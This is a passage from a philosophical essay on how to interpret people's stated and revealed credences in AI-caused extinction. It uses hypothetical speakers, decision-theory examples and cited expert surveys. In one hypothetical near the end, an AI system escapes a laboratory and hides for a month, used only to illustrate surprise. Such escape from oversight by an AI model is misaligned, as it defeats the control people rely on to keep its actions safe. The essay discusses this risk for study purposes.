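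Helen's "20 percent" could help an interpreter choose between the columns, and so could other things she says. People often talk about how much good they expect their efforts to do and how much they would mind extinction. Martin's support for a campaign left both questions open. Carlsmith compared the world with and without Anthropic, and said that he cared about his own interests as well as everyone else's. He also described some of his dispositions, saying that he would count it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing what he wanted for the public. He thought the most likely reason he would leave was that he might do more good elsewhere.

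### Sentences held true

In Davidson's earlier account of interpretation, speech provides the basic data. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that the interpreter starts from which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. As with Nadia, the interpreter first learns the words for visible things, then moves on to sentences about things neither speaker nor interpreter can see.

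The interpreter has learned what Helen means by "20 percent" from her sentences about dice, rain and discounts before reaching "There is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone". If Helen holds that sentence true, she believes that the chance is 20 percent.

If her conduct seemed to conflict with that belief, the interpreter might reconsider what she means by "20 percent". Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* traces the principle of charity to Quine's advice to translators that a startlingly false statement probably conceals a difference of language. Helen might use "20 percent" to mean "worryingly likely", but only when she talks about AI, since she multiplies and divides percentages in the usual way when she talks about rain. Without some sign of a special usage, it is simpler to conclude that she means 20 percent and sometimes acts unwisely.

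Ellis objects that Davidson relies on the assumption that other people can in principle interpret everything in a person's mind, and does very little to defend it. Someone who thinks credences are inner states could reject that assumption and still accept Helen's statement as good evidence of what she believes.

### Assertions as acts

Lewis thought the method he drew from Davidson's work relied too much on language as evidence of what people believe, and neglected both nonverbal behavior and the fact that language is a social practice. His own method treats speech as one more kind of behavior. The interpreter first finds the person's beliefs and desires, and only then works out what their words mean.

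Lewis would explain why Helen makes the noise "twenty percent" by appealing to a convention. In his example, Karl's language has a word for announcing a lion. Karl wants to avoid calling it out unless a lion is present, and he believes that his companions want the same. When he hears the word, he believes there is a lion, and he believes that his companions respond in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two halves of the convention as truthfulness and trust. Being truthful in a language means uttering a sentence only if you believe what it means, and being trusting means believing what other people's sentences mean.

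It is therefore reasonable for Helen to make the noise if she wants to keep to the convention and believes that the chance is 20 percent. Someone with a credence of 1 percent would need a different reason to make it. Lewis also says that a person's beliefs should normally show in what they are disposed to say, unless they have a special reason for deception or secrecy.

This gives speech an advantage over bets on extinction, which can't pay the winner in time. Helen gets any benefit of being truthful, such as an honest conversation or a clear conscience, right away.

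The drawback is that nobody can check Helen's estimate. If a weather forecaster keeps saying "20 percent" and it rains on half of those days, people will notice and stop trusting her. Helen's forecast is about a single event, so humanity's survival wouldn't show that 20 percent was wrong, and nobody would be left to judge the forecast if humanity died out.

Some people don't trust these statements. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or an attempt to market the company through fear. A commenter under Carlsmith's post calls it a very common opinion that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. But Lewis's convention covers a whole language, and it doesn't lapse for one subject because some listeners are suspicious. An interpreter who prefers the marketing explanation has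 to attribute to the speaker a motive for deception that fits the rest of their behavior. Nothing about Hubinger, Carlsmith or Coxon requires such a motive, since their choices are reasonable given the credences and reasons they stated.

If Helen is being truthful, it is less clear what she believes. She may be describing her own state of mind, believing that her credence is 20 percent, and she could be mistaken about that. Or she may mean that the evidence supports 20 percent. She could believe this because several respected colleagues say so, while her own credence remains much lower. An interpreter would expect both beliefs to usually match her credence, since people usually know roughly how confident they are and try to follow the evidence. But her statement is direct evidence only of whichever of these beliefs it expresses.

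### Beliefs and opinions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett separated what people say from what guides their behavior more sharply than Davidson or Lewis did. In *How to Change Your Mind* (1978), he used "belief" for the states we attribute to people and animals to explain and predict what they do, and "opinion" for a commitment to the truth of a sentence. A dog can believe that its dinner is ready, but it has no opinions, because it has no sentences to commit itself to. Dennett thought that a person's opinions and beliefs usually correspond fairly well, and that we can predict behavior from opinions only when they do. When they differ, the result may be self-deception or weakness of will.

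"20 percent" is at least Helen's opinion. *Interpretivism and norms* (Curry, 2020) explains that Dennett counts an attribution of belief as correct if it belongs to the interpretation that best predicts the person's behavior. On this view, whether 20 percent is also Helen's credence depends on whether attributing it to her helps to predict what else she does. Davidson instead looks for the interpretation that makes the person most intelligible.

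For many AI researchers, a fairly high credence predicts a good deal of what they do. Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy investigating questions like how dangerous AI might be. Someone who attributed a credence of one in a million to him would have had trouble predicting that career, or his long public explanation of his next job. But if Martin says "thirty percent" over dinner, we can predict that he will say something similar at the next dinner, and not much else. Dennett could reasonably say that Martin has an opinion about AI catastrophe but no definite credence in it.

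Even in Helen's case, if the aim is to predict her behavior, there is more reason to assign her a broad range of credences than an exact figure, because she would sign the same letters and read the same papers at 15 percent as at 25.

### When words and acts disagree

So far, Helen's words and actions are compatible, because she could think her work is harmless or useful. To find a real conflict, we need a choice that depends on how likely she thinks catastrophe is.

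Helen's manager lets her choose between two projects that she would enjoy equally. One would remove a twentieth of the risk that AI will kill everyone. The other would remove a fifth of the risk that a pandemic will kill everyone, a risk she puts at 2 percent. She accepts all these figures and thinks the two kinds of extinction are equally bad. The pandemic project would lower the chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points. If her credence in AI catastrophe is 20 percent, the AI project would lower that chance by 1 point, so she should choose the AI project. The pandemic project is better only if her credence is below 8 percent. Helen says her credence is 20 percent but picks the pandemic project, and she does the same whenever a similar choice comes up.

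An interpreter who wants to give Helen a single credence has to compromise. If it is 20 percent, her words are accurate, but she gives up 0.6 points of safety with each choice. If it is 7 percent, her choices are reasonable, but the number she states is almost three times too high. If it is 10 percent, she states twice her credence and gives up only 0.1 points with each choice. These may be equally good compromises of the kind Lewis accepted, like those that might arise in interpreting a compulsive thief's confused desires. If so, there is no fact about which of the three credences Helen has. But 1 percent is a worse interpretation than 7 percent, because it makes her words much less accurate without making her choices any more reasonable.

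The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have proposed a different model, in which a person can have several credences in the same proposition. They represent a single state of mind by a family of credence functions, each of which applies when the person faces a particular kind of choice. The model helps to explain ordinary failures of memory. Somebody who can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" may still know how to spell "dreamt". Lewis had described a similar division in himself. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east and west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north and south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different parts of this inconsistent picture on different occasions.

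On a fragmented interpretation, Helen's credence could be 20 percent when somebody asks her about the risk and 5 percent when she chooses a project. Her answer and her choice would then each be reasonable given the credence that applied at the time.

This explanation is too easy if the interpreter can add another fragment whenever Helen does something surprising, but it does suggest a test. Her manager could ask her to write down her credence in AI catastrophe just before choosing. If the 20 percent simply didn't come to mind when she chose projects, writing it down should lead her to switch to the AI project. If she wrote "20 percent" and still chose the pandemic project, the number would look more like an opinion that doesn't guide her choices.

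Eric Schwitzgebel, in *In-Between Believing* (2001), denies there must be a yes-or-no answer in such cases. In his view, to believe something is to have most of the dispositions we associate with believing it, including dispositions to feel and infer as well as to act and speak. In a later example, a professor called Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised when Black students make clever remarks. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes what she argues or that she doesn't. Once we have described her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she believes.

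Helen might be in a similar state. She defends the 20 percent figure in arguments and lies awake after reading bad news about AI, but chooses her projects as though the risk were much lower. Schwitzgebel's view would let us say all of this without deciding on a number. But his view works less well for an exact credence than for Juliet's belief. Most people have a good idea how somebody who believes in racial equality behaves, but few have any idea how somebody with a 20 percent credence in human extinction should behave differently from somebody with a 10 percent credence.

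Curry thinks the answer can also depend on who is interpreting. In his example, a Catholic parishioner says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", but she attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed. Her deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she doesn't believe in the resurrection. Her priest thinks that taking part in the life of the church is the surest sign of belief, and concludes that she does. The deacon and the priest agree about everything she says, feels and does. Davidson would insist one of them is mistaken. Dennett would side with whichever of them could better predict her behavior, and if neither could, he would say there was no deeper fact to settle the question. Curry argues that both may be right, each relative to his own idea of what belief is.

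If Curry is right, one of Helen's friends could correctly say that her credence is 20 percent and another could correctly say that it is 5 percent. Her credence would then be indeterminate, even if each friend's method gave an exact result. It would also be unclear what the friends were disagreeing about.

### How exact is "20 percent"?

Real statements about AI risk are seldom as definite as Helen's. Carlsmith's "double-digit" could mean 10 percent or 90, and he meant humanity permanently losing control as well as extinction. Hubinger gave a lower limit and a period of ten years. Asked for the probability that AI will destroy humanity, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025), which could include disasters that most people would survive. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that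 the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more exact would be a guess.

Others warn without giving a number. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed that no company had made AI safe enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer". Someone could sincerely say that whether their credence in catastrophe was 2 percent or 50 percent.

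Helen does give a number, and its meaning is clear from how people use percentages for dice and weather forecasts. But a sentence can have an exact meaning without the speaker having an exact credence. Suppose that people who talk about AI risk usually round to the nearest ten, and that their listeners know this. Helen would then truthfully say "20 percent" at any credence between about 15 and 25 percent. If she uses the number only to answer this question, neither the convention nor the rest of her behavior can narrow that range.

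She could give an interpreter more evidence by comparing the risk with more familiar chances. If she always said that AI catastrophe was more likely than rolling a six and less likely than drawing a diamond from a pack of cards, her credence would be between about 17 and 25 percent. These comparisons are only speech, but they connect her view of AI with chances that she understands from experience. If she changed her answer about the six from one week to the next without learning anything new, we would have a reason to widen the range.

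The number would also mean more if she reasoned with it. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it. His estimates were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent. He later raised his total to more than 10 percent. Someone who reasons like this has to revise the total when a step starts to look more likely, so an interpreter can learn about the total from what the person says about each step.

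But small uncertainties about the steps compound. Raising each of the first five estimates by a tenth would give a result of about 8 percent, and lowering each by a tenth would give about 3 percent. Few people could say whether their credence in one of those steps was 40 percent or 44.

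## Four interpreters who disagree about what is reasonable

Helen states a number, so her interpreter can check how well it fits the rest of what she does. Karl has read about AI risk for a year without stating a number or changing his life. An interpreter can still apply charity and assign him the credence that would be reasonable after that reading. But people disagree about what is reasonable. Eriksson and Hájek illustrate this with four interpreters, Bob, Carol, Ted and Alice, who each interpret Karl by different standards.

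### The same articles, four credences

Suppose all four interpreters know every physical fact about Karl, including how he would react to any piece of news, and agree about what his articles said. Each then asks what a reasonable person would conclude.

Bob would go by the record of past predictions. One article listed 98 predictions that something would soon wipe out humanity, all of them false. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an event by adding 1 to the number of times it has happened, then dividing by the number of times it could have happened plus 2. The result is 1 in 100, so Bob gives Karl a credence of 1 percent.

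Carol thinks that non-experts should believe what the typical expert believes. Another article reported that the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 percent, so she attributes a 5 percent credence to Karl.

Ted thinks a reasonable reader would work through the argument. Going by the articles, he puts the chance that somebody builds AI far more capable than people at 80 percent, the chance that people then lose control of it at 50 percent, and the chance that this kills everyone at 50 percent. He multiplies these and attributes a credence of 20 percent to Karl.

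Alice thinks that people who build something more capable than themselves should expect it to destroy them unless they have good evidence that it won't. She starts with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, or odds of 3 to 1. The articles reported some progress in making AI safe, and she thinks such progress is twice as likely if humanity will survive as if it won't. That halves the odds to 3 to 2, so she attributes to Karl a credence of 60 percent.

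Karl's conduct doesn't rule out any of these figures. In the earlier pension example, saving was the better choice at any credence below 75 percent. Karl has never given money to a campaign against the risk, but Bob can explain this by saying that Karl thinks the danger is small, and Alice can explain it by saying that Karl thinks his money would make no difference.

### How far informed people differ

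The four interpreters disagree no more than people who know a good deal about AI do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The researchers would presumably have given lower figures for extinction alone, and they answered before any of today's models existed.

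An audience at a public event at Harvard University gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey with nearly the same question, but with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses and ranges offered as answers. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. These people had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most.

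The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel of experts made in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. The median forecast was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10 percent if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Two interpreters could therefore differ by a factor of five just because they disagreed about how much progress Karl should expect.

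Individual opinions vary even more. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

These figures don't show that every credence between 0 and 99 percent is reasonable. Charity depends on what it would be reasonable to believe given Karl's evidence, and the people in the surveys have different evidence from Karl and from one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Two researchers who answered 1 percent and 50 percent might give closer answers if they had read the same things. But Bob and Alice are already considering the same articles, and they disagree about how to reason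 from them.

In November 2026, Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys, and so may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. An interpreter who gave Karl 10 percent on this basis would be using Carol's method indirectly.

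The interpreters could also look at how Karl reasons about other subjects. If he takes the experts' word about vaccines and bridges, that favors Carol's figure over Alice's, because his own habits would lead him to it. But experts on vaccines and bridges mostly agree, so the median and the mean of their opinions are nearly the same. On AI, researchers' median estimate is 5 percent and their mean is about 16 percent. We can't tell from Karl's habit of trusting experts which of these he would follow, and he may never have thought about it.

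### Whether the disagreement belongs to Karl

Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson later examined what follows if interpretivism is true. In the version they consider, a person's state of mind is the set of probability and utility functions that best rationalize the person's dispositions. If the set contains more than one probability function, the person's credence is indeterminate.

On this version, if the four interpretations make equally good sense of Karl's dispositions, all four credences are in his set. So are 2 percent and 40 percent, if we can pair them with suitable utilities. Hájek and Smithson's set depends only on what rationalizes Karl's behavior, so nobody has to judge which credences are reasonable on his evidence. Adding a requirement of charity can only shrink the set, and how much it shrinks depends on whose standards we use.

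We could be fair to all four interpreters by keeping every credence that at least one of them allows, but Eriksson and Hájek object that having more interpreters can't make Karl's mind vaguer. Suppose Bob, Carol and Ted live on Karl's street, and then Alice moves in. Karl's credence would go from indeterminate between 1 and 20 percent to indeterminate between 1 and 60 percent, although nothing about Karl had changed. If everyone but Carol moved away, his credence would be exactly 5 percent. And two physically identical men with different neighbors could have different credences, which Lewis's starting assumption rules out.

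Curry, who thought that the deacon and the priest might both be right about the parishioner, could avoid the objection by saying that Karl's credence is 1 percent by Bob's standards and 60 percent by Alice's. Alice's arrival then adds a way of describing Karl without changing him. The drawback is that the question "What is Karl's credence?" has no answer until we say whose standards we mean.

### Only the ideal interpretation counts

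An interpretivist who doesn't want to accept that consequence can say that only the ideal interpretation counts, whether or not anybody ever produces it. An ideal interpreter would know all the physical facts and never reason badly. That makes the neighbors irrelevant, and it might also rule out some of the figures. Bob's record of false alarms is weaker evidence than he thinks, because if any of the 98 predictions had come true, nobody would have survived to write the article. Alice gets most of her 60 percent from a starting point she does little to justify. An ideal interpreter might reject both Bob's and Alice's figures and still be unable to choose between Carol's 5 percent and Ted's 20.

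It is also hard to say what would make an interpreter ideal. If she is ideal because she gets Karl's credence right, the account is circular, because Karl would already need to have a credence for her to get right, and her interpretation was supposed to explain what having one is.

If the interpreter is ideal because she has the correct standards of reasonable belief, it matters whether only one set of standards is correct. Philosophers call the claim that any body of evidence makes exactly one credence reasonable "Uniqueness". If Uniqueness is true, the ideal interpretation gives Karl a single credence. But on that interpretation nobody can misjudge their evidence, which is Buchanan and Dogramaci's objection to Williams.

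If Uniqueness is false, Carol's and Ted's standards might both be correct, in which case two ideal interpreters would disagree. By Lewis's rule for ties, Karl's credence would then be indeterminate between 5 and 20 percent. This indeterminacy wouldn't depend on who had moved into the street or on whether anyone ever interpreted him. So appealing to an ideal interpretation answers Eriksson and Hájek's objection, but it may not give Karl a single credence.

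### How to read a credal set

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee. Each probability function in the set gives the opinions of one member, and the committee as a whole represents the person's beliefs. On the usual reading, the person holds any opinion that every member shares.

Suppose Karl's committee consists of Bob's, Carol's and Ted's interpretations, with credences in AI catastrophe of 1, 5 and 20 percent. All three credences are below 50 percent, so it is true that Karl considers catastrophe less likely than not. They are also below 25 percent, so it is true that he considers it less likely than a coin landing heads twice in a row. But the chance of rolling a six is about 17 percent, and only Ted's credence is above that, so it is neither true nor false that Karl considers catastrophe less likely than rolling a six. If we add Alice's interpretation,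 with a credence of 60 percent, it is no longer true that he considers catastrophe less likely than not.

The encyclopedia warns that a range of numbers leaves out part of what the committee believes. Suppose the committee has two members. One gives catastrophe a 2 percent chance if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, and the other gives it 4 percent and 20 percent. Both think rapid progress would make catastrophe five times as likely, so we can say that Karl thinks so too. From the ranges alone, 2 to 4 percent and 10 to 20 percent, we could say only that he thinks rapid progress would multiply the risk by a factor between 2.5 and 10.

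When Karl learns something new, each member updates separately. Suppose he hears a warning that, on both Carol's and Ted's interpretations, is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Carol's 5 percent then rises to about 17 percent, and Ted's 20 percent rises to 50. Karl is now more worried on every interpretation, but the gap between Carol's and Ted's figures has grown from 15 percentage points to about 33.

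### When the evidence is thin

Many philosophers defend credal sets for a reason unrelated to interpretation. They think some evidence is too thin or unspecific to support any exact credence, so a reasonable person wouldn't have one. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates this view before attacking it. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to insist on a credence of exactly 54 percent that the next object will be toothpaste, and a faster brain or a better computer wouldn't help you find the right number. Perhaps the reasonable attitude is a range, such as 10 to 80 percent.

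This view is about what a person ought to believe, whereas Hájek and Smithson's argument from interpretivism is about what makes it true that the person believes it. Interpretations can tie even when the person has excellent evidence. Elga also mentions a biased coin that has landed heads on 83 percent of thousands of tosses. Somebody who had watched the tosses but didn't care how the coin landed, and would never bet on it, might have no dispositions that fit a credence of 83 percent better than one of 60 percent. Charity would easily settle which credence to assign in that case, but rationalization alone would not.

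Conversely, a gambler might always value a dollar ticket on the toothpaste at exactly 54 cents, whatever else we offered her. Her credence would then be 54 percent, even if the evidence didn't justify such a precise figure.

Thin evidence can also affect interpretation through charity. A fifth interpreter might say that Karl's articles don't support any exact number, so the reasonable response to them is a range from 2 to 40 percent. She would then attribute that whole range to him. If hers were the only good interpretation, Karl's judgment would be indeterminate in Levi's sense. A tie between Carol's and Ted's interpretations would not be enough to make it so.

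Hájek and Smithson have another argument that doesn't assume interpretivism. A reasonable person's credences should match what they believe the objective chances are. If Karl thinks the objective chance of AI catastrophe is indeterminate, perhaps because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, his credence should be indeterminate too. To use this argument, an interpreter would have to find out what Karl thinks about objective chance, which most people have never considered.

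### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. Elga imagines offering someone two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. This person knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, values each extra dollar equally, and won't change their mind about H between the offers.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
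| Bet A | Loses $10 | Wins $15 |
| Bet B | Wins $15 | Loses $10 |
| Both bets | Wins $5 | Wins $5 |

If her credence in H is precise, she should accept bet A when it is below 60 percent and bet B when it is above 40 percent, so she should accept at least one of them whatever it is. But if her credence is a range from 10 to 80 percent, some members of her committee favor each bet and others oppose it, so it seems she may turn down either one. If she turns down both, she gives up a guaranteed $5 for nothing, and Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

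Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, so Karl's bet would have to be about a related proposition, for example that an AI system will shut down a national power grid by 2030.

Some defenders of imprecise credences accept the result. Levi denied that a rational person must use the same probability function in two different decisions. When the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld heard a coward defined as someone who won't take either side of a bet at certain odds, he replied that "cowards may be rational". Elga admits he has no further argument against this position, and asks us to picture someone who knew that both bets were coming and refused them both.

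Others could add a rule about how to choose. The simplest rule is to act on the midpoint of the range, which is 45 percent for a range from 10 to 80 percent. The person would then accept both bets. But she would also have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and if her evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 45 percent, it seems too thin to support that price.

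Alternatively, her choices might narrow her credence. Turning down bet A would rule out every credence below 60 percent, and she would then accept bet B. Elga objects that choices aren't evidence. A woman who can't decide whether it will rain and puts on a poncho instead of a suede jacket shouldn't become more confident of rain because of what she is wearing.

She might instead plan to accept bet B when she turns down bet A, or judge the two refusals together as an irrational sequence. Elga compares a situation in which a woman called Sally has just turned down bet A with one in which she was never offered it. Accepting bet B now would have the same consequences in both situations, and she cares only about the consequences. So refusing it can't be irrational in one situation and rational in the other. Some theorists reply that people who keep to their plans do better overall. Elga thinks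 a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a bare rule against breaking mirrors.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that Sally cares only about money. Elga grants that she would have a reason to keep her plan if breaking it made her feel guilty or caused her trouble. Most people dislike breaking their plans, so the planning proposal could work for Karl even if it fails for Sally.

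Elga's conclusion also barely weakens the argument from ties. Elga points out that requiring precise credences is compatible with rejecting Uniqueness. The same evidence might permit both a credence of exactly 5 percent and one of exactly 20 percent, in which case Carol and Ted could disagree without either being wrong. Karl can also still decide what to do when there is a tie. Each credence in Hájek and Smithson's set comes with its own utilities, and if every pair of credence and utilities makes perfect sense of what Karl would do, they all recommend the same choices.

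If Karl refused both bets and we assumed he cared only about money, no precise credence would make perfect sense of his refusals. At 50 percent, he gives up an expected $2.50 on each bet. At 45 percent, he gives up $3.75 on the first and $1.25 on the second. The total is $5 at any credence from 40 to 60 percent, and more outside that range. All the credences within the range might then be equally good compromises. In practice, we would probably question the assumption about money first and conclude that he doesn't like betting.

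### Whether every choice reveals a number

Another objection to indeterminate credences is that people always end up choosing something. Suppose we ask Karl to choose between the risk from AI and the wheel that kills everyone if it lands on red, and require an answer for every possible size of the red section. On this view, his credence is the size at which he switches from taking the wheel to refusing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general claim as a standard behaviorist one: we can say a person liked whatever they chose at least as much as the alternatives, so we never have to say they were undecided.

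The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being undecided between two options from being indifferent, because an indifferent person has concluded that the options are equally good, while an undecided person hasn't reached any conclusion. Joyce adds that we can't tell which choices reveal what a person wants unless we already know other facts about their mind. That is a strong reply for anyone who takes such facts for granted, but an interpretivist who wants to explain them in terms of behavior can't use it as freely.

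The encyclopedia also gives a reply that relies only on behavior. If Karl is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one of them should make him prefer it. Suppose he can't choose between the risk from AI and a wheel with a 10 percent chance of red. If he is indifferent because his credence is exactly 10 percent, he should prefer a wheel with a 9 percent chance to the risk from AI. If he still can't choose, his dispositions show that he was undecided rather than indifferent.

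Forcing Karl to answer wouldn't change this. He might take a wheel with a 12 percent chance of red on Monday and refuse one with an 8 percent chance on Tuesday. Anyone who thinks every choice reveals a precise credence must say that his credence fell from at least 12 percent on Monday to at most 8 percent on Tuesday. He had read nothing about AI in between, so charity counts against that explanation. It is more reasonable to say that he had no settled preference on either day and picked an answer because we asked for one.

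## The monk who has beliefs and no preferences

Karl couldn't choose between the risk from AI and the wheel, but he has plenty of other preferences for an interpreter to work with. Eriksson and Hájek imagine a Zen Buddhist monk who has no preferences. He looks across a valley and believes that the mountain on the far side is Everest and not K2. But he is indifferent among all things, including whether to accept or refuse a bet on which mountain it is.

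An interpreter can't use Rationalization to learn anything about what this monk believes. If every outcome has the same utility for him, so does every act, and whatever he does is reasonable at any credence. If he sits still, his credence that he is looking at Everest could as easily be 1 percent as 99 percent.

Suppose the monk has also read about AI and gives catastrophe a 30 percent chance. None of his choices would show it. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that if such a monk is conceivable, any account that ties the concept of credence to preferences is wrong. Anyone who agrees can reject the first step of the argument for wide indeterminacy and say that Martin's credence is merely hidden from us.

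### Whether there could be such a monk

A common response is that even a monk would rather see suffering end than be kicked in the shins. David Christensen's *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) gives a reason to think that a person without preferences could still have beliefs. We care about some things more than others, and we can imagine gradually caring less about more of them. It doesn't seem that someone who ended up caring about nothing would have lost all his beliefs.

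Elliott also finds the monk conceivable but thinks this hardly matters, because people with ordinary preferences raise the same problem. Nadia's preferences fitted both a credence of half a percent and one of 50 percent, and the monk's lack of preferences fits every credence. Elliott thinks the monk refutes only the claim that a person's preferences at a given moment always determine their credences, and doubts that many philosophers ever held that view. Ramsey, for example, treated beliefs as causes of preferences.

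Interpretivists who rely on charity have a simple answer to the original case. The monk can see the mountain, and if he has lived in the valley for years, he has surely learned its name. He would be unreasonable to doubt that it is Everest, so a charitable interpreter says he believes it.

Elliott therefore describes a harder case with two monks, Zee and Zed, who have lived the same kind of life and had the same evidence but have different credences. Suppose Zee gives AI catastrophe a 1 percent chance and Zed gives it 30 percent. The principle of charity can't distinguish them, because whatever is reasonable for one is reasonable for the other. Lewis's principle of fit can't either, because it depends on what each monk would do after any possible evidence, and both would remain indifferent whatever they learned. One of them may have misjudged the evidence, but people sometimes do. It would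 be much less strange for them to disagree about AI after reading the same articles than to disagree about a mountain in front of them.

An interpretivist could answer that there is no fact about which monk has which credence. Elliott mentions this as one reply open to the philosopher Patrick Maher, who regards credences as a device for interpreting people's preferences.

### Credence as a primitive notion

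Eriksson and Hájek propose that credence is a primitive notion, one we can't define in simpler terms. We can still say a good deal about it, for example that a higher credence in rain usually makes people more likely to take an umbrella, and that dark clouds usually raise that credence. But on this view the credence explains why someone takes an umbrella and isn't itself a tendency to take one, just as a fever explains a high thermometer reading but isn't the reading itself.

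Christensen adds that credences explain much besides choices. A woman may do well at a party because she is confident that people will like her, and an athlete may perform badly because he expects to fail. A meteorologist grows more confident of rain because her beliefs about weather systems have changed. Patients who are confident that they have taken an effective medicine often get better even if the pill had no active ingredient, and their recovery doesn't come from choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

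These effects also tend to go together. Someone who thinks there is an intruder in the house will be afraid, will say there is an intruder, and would bet on it. Christensen objects that if the belief were only a disposition to prefer certain bets, it would be a mystery why that disposition went along with fear. The natural explanation is that a single state of mind causes the fear, the statement and the bet.

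Christensen's examples count against defining credences by preferences alone, but not against every form of interpretivism. An interpreter can ask which credences make best sense of a person's fears and inferences as well as their choices. Christensen allows that a belief may turn out to consist in its relations to behavior and other mental states, provided enough of those relations are included.

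### Dread, surprise and inference

An interpreter who has learned little from Martin's pension might learn more from what frightens or surprises him. If he lies awake after reading about AI, it is hard to believe his credence in catastrophe is one in a billion.

But Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that many people who know cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Martin could likewise dread AI catastrophe at a credence of 1 percent, while a calmer man slept soundly at 30 percent. Dread also presumably depends on how bad a person thinks the outcome would be. If it is proportional to expected loss, we can't use it to tell a low credence and a large loss from a higher credence and a smaller loss, just as we couldn't use Karl's donations.

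Surprise doesn't have this defect, because how much an event surprises us depends on how likely we thought it was, and we can be surprised by things we don't care about. Suppose Martin hears that an AI system has escaped from a laboratory and hidden for a month. Before the news, he thought this had a 60 percent chance of happening this year if catastrophe was coming and a 10 percent chance if it wasn't. If his credence in catastrophe was 30 percent, he gave the escape a 25 percent chance. If it was 1 percent, he gave the escape a 10.5 percent chance, and the news should surprise him more.

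His surprise alone doesn't reveal his credence in catastrophe, because it also depends on how likely he thinks an escape is if a catastrophe is coming (60 percent) and if one isn't (10 percent). If he thought the chance of an escape was about 25 percent even when no catastrophe was coming, he would be just as unsurprised with a credence of 1 percent. The interpreter would need to see how he reacted to many kinds of news, including news of escapes unrelated to extinction.

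His inferences may be more useful. Suppose Martin puts the chance of an Olympic Games in 2060 at 95 percent. There can't be one if everybody is dead, so if his credences obey the rules of probability, he gives extinction before then at most a 5 percent chance. If he has also said that AI has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone by 2060, the two answers conflict. He may have taken the question about the Games to mean "if the world is still here", as most people would, or he may not have connected the two subjects. An interpreter could find out by pointing out the conflict and seeing which figure he changes, although he might be forming a new opinion rather than reporting an old one.

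The arguments that a person finds pressing are weaker evidence of what she believes. Somebody who thinks extinction is fairly likely has good reason to examine every argument that AI is safe. But a philosophy student may spend a month on an argument she is sure is wrong, just because she can't find the mistake.

### Changing what the monks want

Zee and Zed would show no dread, assuming dread requires caring about something. Elliott proposes telling them apart by asking what each would prefer if his beliefs stayed the same but his desires changed.

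Elliott explains the method with an imaginary robot called Robo. Robo has two compartments in its head, labeled "bel" and "des", and its preferences depend on the settings of both. Different pairs of settings can produce the same preferences, so its current preferences may not reveal the setting of "bel". But observers can keep "bel" fixed, try every setting of "des", and record the preferences each one produces. Elliott argues that two different sets of credences would produce different complete records, as long as Robo follows something like expected utility theory and its desires can vary widely enough.

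We could apply this to the monks by supposing that each wanted only for an automatic bell to ring, whether or not anyone was alive to hear it. One device will ring the bell if AI kills everyone, and another will ring it if a wheel lands on red. Zee would prefer the wheel if its chance of red were above 1 percent, but Zed would prefer it only above 30 percent. This comparison avoids the problem with bets on extinction because the prize is worth as much to the monks after everyone is dead as before.

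Lewis thought that a basic craving for a saucer of mud made no sense, and he might have said the same about the bell. But a more ordinary desire would also distinguish the monks. If both wanted humanity to survive, they would differ in the earlier choice between the risk from AI and a wheel that kills everyone.

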